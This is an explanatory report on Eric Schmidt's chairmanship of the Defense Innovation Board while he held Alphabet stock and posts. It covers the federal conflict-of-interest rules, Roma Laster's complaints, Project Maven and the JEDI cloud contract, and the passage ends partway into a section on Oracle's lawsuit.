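# Eric Schmidt at the Defense Innovation Board: his Alphabet ties, his investments and the conflict-of-interest dispute

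## Schmidt's posts, his holdings and the ethics rules that applied

Eric Schmidt, an American businessman and former computer engineer, was Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011. He then became executive chairman of Google and later of Alphabet, the parent company Google formed in 2015. From 2016 to 2020 he also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside experts that advised the Pentagon on technology. From 2018 he sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that Congress created to recommend AI policy. He remained a large Alphabet shareholder while Google sold, or hoped to sell, cloud computing and AI to the military. Roma Laster, a Defense Department employee who worked with the board, filed a complaint about his conflicts of interest, and a privacy group later raised similar questions about the commission. Schmidt has said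 he followed the rules. Much of the dispute is therefore about what the rules were, and they forbid much less than the everyday phrase "conflict of interest" suggests.

### The board, 2016 to 2026

Ashton Carter, then Secretary of Defense, offered Schmidt the chairmanship at the 2016 World Economic Forum in Davos. According to The New York Times' *‘I Could Solve Most of Your Problems’* (2020), Schmidt at first declined because he was busy and had no military background. Carter argued that the armed forces, once a center of innovation, had fallen behind companies like Google and Facebook in software and AI. This account of the conversation comes from Schmidt, and Carter did not respond to the newspaper.

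The Pentagon announced Schmidt's appointment as chairman on 2 March 2016. Reisinger (2016), in *Alphabet’s Eric Schmidt Will School Pentagon on Innovation*, reported that the board would advise on how to adopt technology faster, including "mobile and cloud applications", and would stay out of military operations and strategy. Carter and Schmidt would choose the other members together.

Under the Department of Defense's *Charter Defense Innovation Advisory Board* (2016), filed that April, the board advised the Secretary and Deputy Secretary of Defense, who were free to ignore its advice. It had no power to buy anything. The charter allowed it at most 15 members, one full-time post and about $600,000 a year. By December, the department's *Charter Defense Innovation Board* (2016) had raised those figures to 20 members, seven posts and $1.5 million.

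Schmidt was interested in the Pentagon's procurement practices from early on, though not necessarily in specific purchases. According to the Defense Innovation Board's *DIB Public Meeting Minutes* (2017), he told the July meeting that there was a large gap between Silicon Valley thinking and the way the Pentagon made decisions and bought things, and that the board's core mission was to recommend how to close it.

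The Pentagon did not write a limit on the board's role in procurements into the charter until April 2020. The Department of Defense's *Charter Defense Innovation Board* (2020) provides that the board "is not established to advise on individual DoD procurements". It also bars the Pentagon from assigning the board any matter that would require a member to participate personally and substantially in a procurement. Neither 2016 charter has such a clause, and neither does the renewal notice that the Department of Defense (2018) published, though the notice is only a summary. The clause may simply be standard text, since the Department of Defense's *Defense Science Board* charter, which governed an older committee of scientific advisers, has the same wording. It could also be read as a response to the complaints about Schmidt.

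In January 2026 the Pentagon, now also known by its older name, the Department of War, merged the two committees into a Science, Technology and Innovation Board. The department's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board* charter allows up to 40 members and lapses after two years unless the department renews it. One of the Defense Innovation Board's best-known products was a set of ethical principles for military AI, which the Pentagon adopted in 2020. Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) noted that the department's January 2026 AI strategy does not mention those principles.

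### His posts and his shares

| Period | Alphabet | The board | The commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 to December 2017 | Executive chairman and director | Chairman | Not yet created |
| January 2018 until his appointment to the commission | Director and adviser | Chairman | None |
| Later 2018 to June 2019 | Director and adviser | Chairman | Member, then chairman |
| June 2019 to early 2020 | Adviser at $1 a year | Chairman | Chairman |
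| Early 2020 to 15 September 2020 | Adviser for part of the period (end date disputed) | Chairman | Chairman |
| After 15 September 2020 | None | None | Chairman until 2021 |

Published accounts disagree about when Schmidt left the Defense Innovation Board, and some put his departure as late as November 2020. He signed the board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2020) for 5 March as chairman. Mark Sirangelo, a former space-industry executive, signed the *Open Meeting Minutes* (2020) for 15 September as chairman, though they still list Schmidt among the voting members. FedScoop's *Eric Schmidt and other founding Defense Innovation Board members depart* reports that Sirangelo took over at the September meeting and that Schmidt's four-year term ended that day.

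Press accounts differ on when his work for Alphabet ended. The New York Times reported on 2 May 2020 that he had left the company's board in June 2019 but was still on the payroll as an adviser, with two assistants at Google's headquarters. According to other accounts, he stopped advising the company in February 2020. Either way, he chaired the Defense Innovation Board for more than three years while he was an Alphabet director and for at least another seven months while he was an adviser to the company.

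Giving up his seat as a director ended Schmidt's duties to Alphabet, but he still held shares in the company. The New York Times put his holding at $5.3 billion in 2020, out of a fortune of about $13 billion. A one percent change in Alphabet's share price would have changed the value of that holding by $53 million.

### The rules, from appointment to supervision

Schmidt served as a special government employee, a category for part-time or temporary federal appointees who expect to work no more than 130 days in a year. "We work for free as special government employees," he told the audience in March 2020, according to the Defense Innovation Board transcript. The criminal conflict-of-interest statute applies to special government employees even if they are unpaid. It does not apply to advisory committee members appointed as "representatives", who speak openly for an industry or a group. The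 Department of Defense ruled out representatives for this board from the start. Members had to give their own best judgment, without representing any point of view, and "in a manner that is free from conflict of interest".

That phrase still allowed members to have outside interests. The same charter called for people with a record of leading large private companies, or of adopting or developing new technology. Carter wanted Schmidt because of Google, so the ethics rules had to cover his ties to the company.

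An outside adviser of this kind normally starts by listing assets, income sources and outside positions on a confidential financial disclosure form, which the public cannot obtain. The form does not ask for dollar values. An ethics official then checks whether the entries overlap with the committee's likely work. If they do, the adviser can sell the asset, stay out of the matter (recusal) or seek written permission to take part (a waiver). Selling is less attractive to an adviser than to a full-time official because special government employees cannot use the tax deferral that Congress offers to officials who sell holdings to avoid a conflict. The Pentagon's own ethics regulation required an employee who stepped aside over a financial interest to notify a supervisor in writing.

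A criminal statute, section 208 of title 18 of the United States Code, determines what counts as an overlap. It forbids executive-branch employees to participate personally and substantially in a "particular matter" in which they know they have a financial interest. The interests of a spouse, a minor child or any organization where the employee works or is a director also count. Under this law, Schmidt's financial interests included his own Alphabet shares and, for as long as he was a director or employee of Alphabet, the company's interests. The statute lists giving advice as a form of participation, so the board's lack of power to buy anything was not in itself a defense. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or up to five years for a willful violation, and the government can seek civil fines instead.

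The restriction applies only to a "particular matter". The Office of Government Ethics, which interprets these laws for the executive branch, defines that in its regulations as a deliberation, decision or action that focuses on specific persons or on a discrete and identifiable class of them. Broad policy aimed at a large and diverse group does not count. In the regulations' examples, a bill to reform the whole health care system is not a particular matter, because it affects everyone in the country, but a regulation capping prescription drug prices is one, because it focuses on drug makers. The matter must also have a direct and predictable effect on the employee's interest. The size of the gain or loss is irrelevant, so a contract too small to move a company's share price can still disqualify a shareholder.

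The rule has exemptions, including one specifically for advisory committees. It lets a special government employee on such a committee take part in a matter that affects a whole class, such as an industry, even if their outside employer belongs to that class, as long as the matter has no special effect on the employer. But this exemption covers interests that arise from employment and expressly excludes stock in the employer. Shareholders have to rely on a separate exemption for small holdings. In Schmidt's years, the limit was $15,000 in a company that was a party to the matter, or $25,000 in any one company if the matter affected a class. His Alphabet stake was more than 200,000 times the higher limit.

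That left an individual waiver, which can cover stock. For an ordinary waiver, the appointing official must find that the interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the employee's service, which would be hard to conclude about a $5.3 billion interest. The statute adds an easier test for advisory committee members. After reviewing the member's disclosure report, the official may certify in writing that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict, whatever the value of the holding. Unlike the disclosure form, a waiver is available to the public on request, though the agency may withhold some details. Neither the board's charters nor The New York Times' account mentions a waiver for Schmidt, but he may still have had one.

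Supervision came from another law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA). It requires committees of outside advisers to have a charter, a fairly balanced membership, and public meetings and records, with some exceptions. The agency must also guard against inappropriate influence on the advice by a special interest. FACA relies on public scrutiny of the committee and does not require individual members to sell particular shares. Each committee has a designated federal officer, a government employee who ensures that it follows the law. The Department of Defense's first charter for the board required this officer to call every meeting, approve every agenda, and attend each meeting in full unless an approved alternate did. The officer could also adjourn meetings. Schmidt's trips took him to about 100 military bases, according to The New York Times, but the charter did not say what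 the officer should do when the chairman visited one.

### Advice on the cloud and advice on a contract

A board member who owned Alphabet shares could probably urge the Pentagon to move its data and software from its own machines to commercial cloud services without breaking section 208, even though Google sells such services and might well gain. The advice looks like broad policy because it would affect every branch of the military and many suppliers, including server makers, software firms, network operators and the contractors who run the old data centers.

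The same member would need a waiver to advise the Pentagon on which company should win JEDI, a planned cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, while Google was competing for it. The statute expressly lists contracts as particular matters, and the outcome would directly affect a bidder whose shares the member owns. Without a waiver, giving that advice would be a crime, whether the member favored Google, a rival or nobody.

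Real advice can fall between these cases. If a recommendation to use the cloud called for a scale or technical design that only a few companies could supply, it would begin to focus on an identifiable class, much as the price cap does with drug makers. The employment exemption might then cover a member's salary from one of those companies, but it would not cover the member's shares. So the wording of the board's recommendations matters more than their general subject.

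Schmidt broke the law only if he took part personally and substantially in a particular matter, knew of a financial interest that it would directly affect, and had no waiver or exemption. A conflict of interest in the ordinary sense requires only that an adviser's wealth may grow if the advice is taken. Schmidt had such a conflict whenever the board encouraged the Pentagon to buy more of what Google sold, though much of that was legal.

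The appearance of a conflict is a separate issue that depends on how the facts would look to an outsider. Under federal ethics rules, employees have a general duty to avoid it. A more specific rule covers matters that involve identifiable parties, such as a company for which the employee works or worked within the past year. If a reasonable person who knew the relevant facts would question the employee's impartiality, the employee should stay out of the matter unless an ethics official authorizes participation. Breaking this rule can bring discipline but is not a crime.

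FACA applies only to groups that legally count as advisory committees, and whether Project Meridian is one is in dispute. The project is a Pentagon study of future warfare whose members include Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril. Three watchdog groups, CREW, Public Citizen and POGO, argue in their *Complaint* (2026), filed on 2 November, that the project is an advisory committee operating illegally without a charter, open meetings or balanced membership. Before the suit, the Pentagon told NPR that MITRE, a nonprofit research contractor, is responsible for the analysis and recommendations and applies conflict-of-interest safeguards, according to The Dispute Index's *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026). The Pentagon did not say whether Musk and Luckey serve as special government employees, the status that put Schmidt under section 208.

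## What Schmidt could see inside the Pentagon, and the barrier with Google

As chairman of the board, Schmidt could visit working military units, attend classified briefings and question the people who used the Pentagon's technology. Companies that sell to the Pentagon would value this knowledge. Warren (2022), a Democratic senator, later warned the Secretary of Defense that advisory seats can give members "an unfair competitive advantage in winning government contracts". Schmidt responded that a barrier separated his work for the Pentagon from Google's.

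### The visits and the travel permission

In July 2016 Schmidt spent much of a day at the headquarters of Special Operations Command in Tampa, looking at prototypes of a robotic exoskeleton and joining operational briefings. On the way to the airport, according to the account its commander, General Raymond Thomas, gave The New York Times, Schmidt told him that the command was terrible at machine learning and that Schmidt could solve most of its problems in a day. Joshua Marcuse, then the board's executive director, was also on the trip and recalled Schmidt noticing how much military work was sitting and watching.

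Schmidt also visited Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, a center for drone operations. *How Amazon and Silicon Valley Seduced the Pentagon* (Bandler, Tsui and Burke, 2019), a joint investigation by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica and Fortune magazine, describes the visit based on the accounts of three people familiar with it. Schmidt watched video of a Predator drone tracking and destroying a truck. One operator complained that he had to toggle between systems with his joystick while flying the drone and following a moving target. On the operations floor, dozens of people were monitoring video feeds, and one visitor, whom the article does not name, remarked that recognition software could do most of this better. According to the Defense Innovation Board's minutes, Schmidt said at a public meeting in January 2017 that he had seen many soldiers and airmen watching things that computers could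 watch more efficiently.

At that meeting he also listed the places board members had visited since October, including Bagram air base in Afghanistan, an aircraft carrier, two military research laboratories and Pacific Command. The Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2016) had announced a closed five-day meeting at Central Command installations that October. By July 2017 his list included the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the Pentagon's intelligence and budget offices.

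The visits had some practical benefits. At an air operations center in Qatar, the board found officers planning refueling flights on a whiteboard. According to the Defense Innovation Board's July 2017 minutes, Air Force developers and the software company Pivotal built a replacement for about $1.5 million, and the officer in charge estimated that it paid for itself within seven days of use. In that case, Schmidt's access led to work for a company other than Google.

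At first, the department's chief of staff had to approve every stop on Schmidt's trips. Three sources told Bandler and colleagues that after James Mattis succeeded Carter in 2017, Schmidt asked for free rein, and Mattis let him and the rest of the board go anywhere and talk to anyone about all but the most secret programs. Three current and former officials called such access unheard of for an executive or director of a company that sells to the government. They said the usual limits reduce the opportunities for bribery and improper influence and stop one supplier from gaining an edge over the others.

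The Pentagon denied that Mattis had extended Schmidt's privileges, which it described as "no more and no less" than under Carter. Mattis's former press secretary, Dana White, said on his behalf that all members had full access and that Mattis had insisted on it. These accounts may be compatible if Schmidt could already visit the same places under Carter but needed approval for each stop, since Mattis could then have removed a check without widening the access. The wording of the travel directive might settle this, but the article does not quote it. The Pentagon's comparison with Carter also does not answer the officials' comparison with other suppliers, because the access could have been unusual under both secretaries.

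Staff also accommodated Schmidt's preference for flying on his own jet, though Pentagon employees could not ride on private planes. At least once, the department flew its employees to him on military aircraft at $25,000 an hour, according to a source who knew the board's spending. The Pentagon said no commercial flights were available.

### Roma Laster's objections

Laster, a former Marine, was the board's designated federal officer, responsible for its legal compliance. She asked how to carry out Mattis's travel directive because she feared it would expose the Pentagon to accusations of favoring certain suppliers. Three board members worked directly or indirectly for Google, and two for United Technologies, a large defense contractor.

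Bandler and colleagues cite only one source for what happened next, a grievance that Laster filed. In it, she alleged that Schmidt threatened to go over her head to Mattis, and that she was ordered to stand down and never speak to Schmidt again. She also alleged that her boss told her that "Mr. Schmidt was a billionaire and would never accept pushback, warnings or limits". Schmidt declined to be interviewed for the article.

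Laster had also written a memo after a briefing at which Schmidt asked which company provided the cloud service for a data project. When the briefer said it was Amazon, Schmidt asked whether they had considered other providers. Laster marked this as a "point of concern" because Schmidt chaired a major cloud provider. Her memo records a specific exchange, which makes it better evidence than a general complaint, but it is still her version. The question could have been innocent, since a technology adviser might ask any team whether it had compared suppliers, and nothing in the published account suggests that Schmidt mentioned Google. Even so, Alphabet's chairman learned which competitor held a particular piece of military work, and a team that heard the question from him might well have thought of Google.

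The dates are uncertain. Bandler and colleagues place the briefing in the months after Mattis gave his permission, which means 2017, but Marcuse told The New York Times that Laster filed her complaint in 2016. He may have misremembered, or there may have been an earlier complaint. Marcuse also called Schmidt "scrupulous and diligent" in avoiding conflicts. He was in a good position to know because he had worked closely with Schmidt, but by then he was working for Google.

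Others saw Laster as an obstacle. One Silicon Valley supporter, unnamed in the ProPublica investigation, called the episode a textbook case of a bureaucracy using "rules, rules, rules" to slow down change. Schmidt held a similar view of the Pentagon. Without mentioning Laster, Schmidt (2018), in *Statement of Dr. Eric Schmidt*, told the House Armed Services Committee that the department's culture "prioritizes compliance over results" and overvalues consensus, stability and transparency at the expense of speed. Someone who believed this would see approving every stop on every trip as the sort of procedure the board existed to remove. The argument works less well against the cloud memo, which recorded a concern and, as far as is known, delayed nothing. Michael Bayer, who had worked with Laster when he chaired another Pentagon advisory board, said she was trying to make sure the board "did the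 right thing".

The Pentagon removed Laster from the board in November 2017 but kept her in the department. The Defense Innovation Board's minutes for January 2018 list Michael Gable, previously her alternate, as the designated federal officer, but give no reason for the change. An unnamed former official told Bandler and colleagues that she lost the post because she insisted that the board follow the rules.

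Even if that is right, Laster's dispute with Schmidt may not have been the cause. In August 2017 she had warned Mattis's chief of staff that Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, was about to join the board without completing a required background check. Mattis had planned to swear him in at Amazon's headquarters, but the Pentagon called off the ceremony hours beforehand. Amazon said it had understood that Bezos did not need a security clearance. Within a few months, Laster had challenged both Schmidt and Bezos and embarrassed the secretary's office. Her grievance failed, but the published account does not say whether officials rejected her version of events or accepted it and found no violation.

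### Which way the barrier worked

On 17 April 2018, after his House testimony, Schmidt said of Alphabet's business with the Pentagon, "There's a rule: I'm not allowed to be briefed," according to Defense One's *Eric Schmidt Didn’t Know That Google Was Working the Pentagon's AI Project*. Google and the Pentagon had agreed on this early on, and the arrangement included screening his emails and other communications for conflicts of interest. The article does not identify the screeners or explain what they looked for. Schmidt said both sides had also kept him out of the JEDI competition.

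By limiting what Google could tell Schmidt, the ban on briefings made it harder for him to shape the board's advice around a particular Google bid. It also gave him some legal protection, because the criminal statute covers only known financial interests. But he would have had no reason to recuse himself from a program if he did not know Google was working on it. For recusal to work, an ethics official who knew about both Google's contracts and the board's agenda would have had to warn him, and Schmidt did not mention anyone with that job.

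The barrier did less to limit what Schmidt could tell Google. He was learning which military tasks were slow, which tools people disliked and what officials hoped to build, and he was Alphabet's executive chairman until December 2017. But disclosing classified information without authorization is a crime, and federal ethics rules forbid employees, including unpaid advisers, from using nonpublic information for private gain. The email screening may also have covered outgoing messages, and he could not have passed on details of JEDI if the Pentagon never gave him any.

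Defense One reported that the barrier separated Schmidt from every part of Alphabet's business that touched the Defense Department. If so, he would have had few natural occasions to share what he had seen with the people selling to the military. But Google's general decisions about image recognition or cloud computing would not necessarily count as defense business. Schmidt could have drawn on what he saw at Creech in a conversation about where to invest, without disclosing a secret and perhaps without noticing. A rule against briefing him could not prevent that. There is no public evidence that he passed on anything improperly, but the barrier, as he described it, relied heavily on his discretion.

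### The test of Project Maven

Project Maven, the Pentagon program to analyze drone video with AI, is the best test of the barrier because Schmidt's board heard about the plan before Google won work on it. On 4 April 2017, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, from the Pentagon's intelligence office, told the board that the Air Force was collecting 22 terabytes of surveillance data a day, which was overwhelming its analysts. He proposed starting with video from tactical drones and delivering a working capability within six months to a year. Schmidt replied that 22 terabytes was not overwhelming with modern computing, according to the Defense Innovation Board's minutes.

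That part of the meeting was public, but Shanahan promised more detail in a classified briefing later that day. The Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2017) lists classified briefings on data and machine learning that afternoon, including one from the intelligence office. In July, Marcuse told the board about Maven by name. He added that some members of "the Board's teams" sat on the project's executive steering group and could give it rapid input, according to the Defense Innovation Board's minutes. The minutes do not name these people, who may have been staff.

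Google was competing for the work at the time. In September 2017 Aileen Black, who led the company's sales to the US government, told colleagues that Google had won a "5-month long race among AI heavyweights", according to The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). A five-month race would have begun around April, the month of Shanahan's briefing.

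Black put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months. Bandler and colleagues put it at $17 million, while the head of Google's cloud business told employees it was only $9 million. Black expected spending on the program to grow to $250 million a year, and she linked it to the Pentagon's wider move to the cloud. Google worked under another contractor, ECS Federal. The Intercept (2018) described this arrangement as an attempt to conceal Google's role.

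Schmidt told Defense One that he learned of Google's involvement from the press, which first reported it in March 2018. This is plausible because the contract was small for Alphabet, Google was keeping it quiet, and Schmidt is not among the people The Intercept named on the email thread. But the deal was also sensitive and strategically important, and he was still the parent company's executive chairman when Google won it.

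By the time he testified to Congress in April 2018, he did know. He still called Maven "the most successful DoD effort to deliver AI to date" and urged the Pentagon to continue on the same path. Schmidt said he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board or Alphabet, but he did not mention Google's role when he praised the project. He later told The New York Times that he had encouraged the Pentagon to pursue Maven but had no part in choosing Google. He also said he had stayed out of discussions about Maven because of the conflict rules. In context, this seems to refer to the debate within Google, where more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest and the company decided in June 2018 not to renew the contract.

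Google won the subcontract a little over a year after Schmidt's visit to Creech. The timing does not prove that he influenced the award, though it looks suspicious. The military already knew that its analysts could not keep up with the video. Amazon and other companies were also competing, and they could have learned the outline of Shanahan's plan from the public session, which 89 people attended. Google's expertise in image recognition would have made it a strong candidate whoever chaired the board. The evidence does support the claim that Schmidt helped build demand for a kind of product that Google sold, as he has more or less said himself.

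Showing that Schmidt helped Google win would require records that connect him to its bid or to the selection. His messages to Google's cloud and sales staff between the Creech visit and the award would be the most useful, especially if they contained details from the classified briefing that rivals did not have. The steering group's membership and minutes would show whether anyone close to him had a say in choosing suppliers. The selection file could clear him, for instance if it showed that officials chose Google on technical tests and had no contact with him about the bidders.

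Some of this may be in the 5,000 pages that the Pentagon found when a reporter requested documents on Maven's use of Google technology. The Intercept (2019) reported that the Pentagon withheld every page as "critical infrastructure security information", which largely covers things like explosives, hazardous chemicals and pipelines. The Pentagon argued that disclosure would help adversaries and endanger lives. Steven Aftergood, a government secrecy specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, doubted that all of it had to be withheld. The blanket refusal is not evidence for or against Schmidt.

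Maven has stayed exempt from freedom of information requests for years, according to a Lawfare review of Katrina Manson's book about the project. Poulson, a former Google employee who protested Schmidt's military work, reported in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that the Pentagon has also confirmed removing public records of about $200 million in related contracts, including a $142 million Maven contract with ECS Federal. Those contracts came after Google's 2017 subcontract, so the removed records are not direct evidence of how Google was chosen. Freedom of information law covers only government records, so Schmidt's messages within Google would probably become public only through a leak, a lawsuit or a congressional investigation.

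## The board's cloud advice and the JEDI contract

JEDI was worth up to $10 billion over ten years to a single supplier, far more than Maven, and Google prepared to bid. Schmidt's board had recommended cloud computing since its first meeting, so critics could say that the chairman of Google's parent company had urged the purchase. The strength of that charge depends on what the board asked for and who turned the idea into a contract with one supplier.

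### The recommendation of October 2016

The board offered 11 interim recommendations at its first meeting on 5 October 2016, as Pellerin reported in *Defense Innovation Board Makes Interim Recommendations* (2016). The tenth was "Make Computing and Bandwidth Abundant". In the full text, issued for the board's January meeting (Defense Innovation Board, 2017), the members asked the Pentagon for a strategy to move quickly to "current industry standards such as cloud computing". They also wanted modern wireless networks, mobile technology and a platform for downloading applications. They complained that getting a system approved for use took a year on average, and they proposed annual targets for cutting the cost of processing, storage and network traffic.

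The board's recommendation did not favor any supplier. It suggested Amazon, Google and Rackspace as benchmarks for the cost targets, and cited Microsoft, Oracle, IBM and Amazon as firms that relied on abundant cloud computing. Comparing costs with the biggest cloud companies would probably make the Pentagon's data centers look expensive. That would help the whole cloud industry, including Google, without giving Google an advantage over its rivals.

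The board's tenth recommendation does not specify how many suppliers or contracts the Pentagon should have, so it does not support Defense One's interpretation of the board's advice as a call for "one big cloud contract". The board did want cost targets "across the enterprise", but "enterprise" here means the whole department, which can have one cloud policy and several suppliers.

The board came closer to asking for a single system in a twelfth recommendation, on data. The Defense Innovation Board's *Fact Sheet on Recommendations for the Public Meeting on January 9, 2017* (2017) describes a "principal storage platform for all or most DoD data". One main platform might well suit one supplier, although the Pentagon could also have built it with several. The members discussed the idea in January but did not vote on it. A document that appears to be a later summary of the recommendation calls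 for better collection, storage and sharing of data, but does not mention using one main platform.

The cloud advice had little immediate effect. On 28 October 2016 Carter announced that he would implement three of the board's recommendations: appoint a chief innovation officer, put more emphasis on computer science and create a center for AI (Pellerin, *Carter to Implement 3 Recommendations from Defense Innovation Board*, 2016).

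The Pentagon had already been moving to the cloud for years, in a scattered way, when the board pressed it to speed up. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* (2020) traces the policy to December 2011, when Congress told the Pentagon to plan a move from its own data centers to commercial cloud services. The department published a strategy for an "enterprise cloud environment" the following July. From late 2014 its branches could buy cloud services directly, and by May 2018 they had more than 500 separate cloud projects.

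### How Mattis came round to the cloud

Mattis was skeptical of the cloud when he became secretary in January 2017. Teresa Carlson, who ran Amazon's cloud sales to governments, met him at a dinner in London that March. She told the inspector general that Mattis could not envision the Pentagon moving to the cloud because of the security risks.

Schmidt had a private lunch with Mattis at the Pentagon in June. Three people familiar with the lunch told Bandler and colleagues that Schmidt said Google's lead over China in AI had shrunk from five years to six months. "Mr. Secretary, they're at your heels," he said, and urged Mattis to take decisive action. Schmidt also recommended cloud computing to Mattis, but the article does not say whether he did so at this lunch. Either way, he was using his own company's position to measure the country's, which is awkward for an adviser who is supposed to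 be independent of that company.

Mattis gave the DoD Office of Inspector General a broader explanation for his change of mind. He had been hearing about cyberattacks and stolen data since his nomination, and the military services complained that their systems could not share information. The CIA, which had already moved to the cloud, assured him that it was secure. The inspector general's chronology of Mattis's role in JEDI does not include the lunch with Schmidt, but the investigators were examining claims that Mattis had favored Amazon, so they had no particular reason to list it.

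In August Mattis toured technology companies on the West Coast. Marcuse, the board's executive director, went with him and prepared his briefing notes for Amazon, Google and Apple. After Mattis met Bezos and the head of Amazon's cloud business on 10 August, an aide wrote that Mattis was "99.9% there" on moving to the cloud. The next day Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told Mattis that "technologically there's no way around going to the cloud". According to Bandler and colleagues, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen told him he would be stupid not to move. By 12 August, another aide wrote, Mattis had "shifted from skeptical to convinced".

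Schmidt's influence on this decision is hard to isolate. The secretary listened to him, and two months after their lunch Google's chief executive made the case for the cloud in person. But Amazon had made the same case a day earlier, apparently with great success, and the CIA's experience probably influenced the secretary, a retired general, more than a technology executive's enthusiasm did.

The board's clearest link to JEDI is through its staff. At the end of the tour, Mattis told Marcuse and other aides to write a memo on how to move the department to the cloud. Marcuse called Chris Lynch, who ran the Defense Digital Service, a small Pentagon unit of software engineers recruited from technology companies. On 13 September Patrick Shanahan, the deputy secretary, created a steering group for the cloud and put Lynch's unit in charge of the first phase. There is no public evidence that Schmidt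 was involved in this assignment, though his board had earlier recommended more money and support for the unit.

### Lynch's single supplier

Lynch wanted one company to run one cloud for the whole department, which could then close all but its most secret data centers. He argued that programmers could fix software everywhere at once and that the Pentagon lacked the expertise to manage several suppliers with different systems. According to Bandler and colleagues, he thought only Amazon, Microsoft and Google could do the job. Opponents in the Pentagon feared that one company's system would be more vulnerable to attack and that the winner would become a monopoly.

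The Pentagon formally decided in July 2018 to award a single contract. The contracting officer, who was legally responsible for the purchase, concluded that this would bring better terms and cost less to administer. The DoD Office of Inspector General later found the decision reasonable and lawful. It attributed the decision to her and the Pentagon's acquisition chief, and assigned the board no role in it. A single contract would also have been risky for Google, which could have been shut out of much of the Pentagon's cloud business for a decade if it lost.

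The Pentagon published a draft of the terms on 7 March 2018. The supplier would need at least three data centers, each more than 150 miles from the others, and JEDI could not make up more than half of the data load on its cloud. Only a handful of companies were big enough to qualify. IBM, Microsoft and Oracle objected, and Oracle's chief Washington executive, Ken Glueck, said the plan "fits Amazon's needs". The Pentagon denied designing the requirements around any company. If they did favor one, the evidence points to Amazon. Defense One reported that officials thought only Amazon could meet the security requirement, because it had already built secret and top secret clouds for the government.

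### The testimony of 17 April 2018

The Pentagon released a second draft on 16 April. Schmidt appeared before the House Armed Services Committee the next day, while Google was preparing a bid, multiple sources told Defense One. In his written statement, he argued that a military that did not pursue cloud computing across the whole organization "isn't serious about winning future conflicts" and that AI was impossible without "modern commercial cloud computing". He called the Pentagon's recent decision to adopt the cloud across the department "an important step" and noted that the board had addressed the same need in October 2016.

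Schmidt's April 2018 statement to Congress is stronger evidence for the critics than his board's original recommendation in 2016, which was general advice given with no contract in view. By April 2018 the Pentagon had published draft terms for a very large purchase, and Schmidt, an Alphabet director, told Congress that the policy behind it was essential. He did not ask for a single supplier, though. He argued that AI projects needed a common foundation instead of separate systems in each part of the military.

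Schmidt responded that he had not known about the contract. He told Defense One after the hearing that he had been "specifically excluded from even being aware of" it "on both sides", and had learned its name only the day before, when it "slipped out". This exclusion was part of the barrier that Google and the Pentagon had set up between his two roles.

Taken literally, the claim is a little surprising, because JEDI was public by then. The Pentagon had held an event for interested companies on 7 March, and on 26 March a nonprofit group had attacked the contract in a full-page advertisement in the New York Post. Schmidt could have read about JEDI in the news despite the rule against briefing him, but someone as busy as he was could also have missed it. No public evidence contradicts his more important claim that he was kept out of Google's bid. That claim does not address the broader charge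 that his advice built demand for what Google sold.

Schmidt had written that he was appearing before the House Armed Services Committee as a private citizen. But in the committee's transcript, *Promoting DOD's Culture of Innovation* (2019), the chairman, Mac Thornberry, introduced him as appearing "only in his capacity with the Defense Innovation Board". Thornberry told members that Schmidt was still a technical adviser to Alphabet but did not mention that he was also a director.

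The criminal conflict-of-interest law could apply to Schmidt's testimony only if he spoke as the board's chairman. Even then it probably did not apply, because he was not discussing a "particular matter".

Schmidt's case can be compared with that of Victor Gavin, a Navy official who attended a meeting about JEDI's acquisition strategy on 5 April 2018, three days after accepting a job with Amazon. Gavin had recused himself from matters involving the company. An ethics adviser had told him he could attend because the Pentagon had not yet invited bids and a general discussion of strategy was not a particular matter involving Amazon. The DoD Office of Inspector General found no violation but said Gavin should have stayed away to avoid the appearance of a conflict. By that standard, Schmidt's more general remarks twelve days after that meeting would also have been legal, although they raised a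 similar problem of appearance.

The rules became much stricter once companies were competing. Stacy Cummings, a senior acquisition official, owned between $15,001 and $50,000 of Microsoft stock, far less than Schmidt's stake in Alphabet. In September 2019, when Microsoft was one of two companies left, she took part in meetings on whether to change or continue the procurement. The inspector general found that she had violated her ethical duties but had not influenced the award, and federal prosecutors declined to charge her.

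### Google's withdrawal and the successor contract

Google dropped out in October 2018, days before bids were due. It objected to the choice of a single supplier and said it would have bid on part of the work if the Pentagon had divided the contract. It also said it could not be sure JEDI would fit the AI principles it had adopted after the Maven protests, and that parts of the work required government certifications it did not have.

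These reasons make it harder to argue that Schmidt's advice shaped JEDI for Google's benefit. Google wanted several suppliers, but the Pentagon insisted on one. But Schmidt could still have had a conflict earlier, when Google hoped to win the contract, even though it did not bid in the end.

The inspector general counted seven proposals for the JEDI contract, while Bandler and colleagues reported four bidders. The Pentagon eliminated Oracle and IBM, leaving Amazon and Microsoft, and chose Microsoft on 25 October 2019. Amazon sued, alleging serious errors in the evaluation and improper pressure from President Trump. In February 2020 a judge stopped work on the contract after finding that Amazon was likely to show an error in one part of the evaluation.

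The Pentagon canceled JEDI in July 2021, and Google earned nothing from it. In December 2022, more than two years after Schmidt had left the board, the Pentagon awarded a department-wide successor, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The four companies would compete for individual orders. The new contract was consistent with the board's 2016 recommendations, which shows that the board's advice had never required a single supplier.

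### The conflicts that Oracle took to court

The lawsuits over JEDI's conflicts of interest were about Amazon. Oracle protested to the Government Accountability Office, which reviews complaints about federal contracts, and lost in November 2018. It then sued in the Court of Federal Claims, arguing among other things that Pentagon employees with ties to Amazon had tainted the process.

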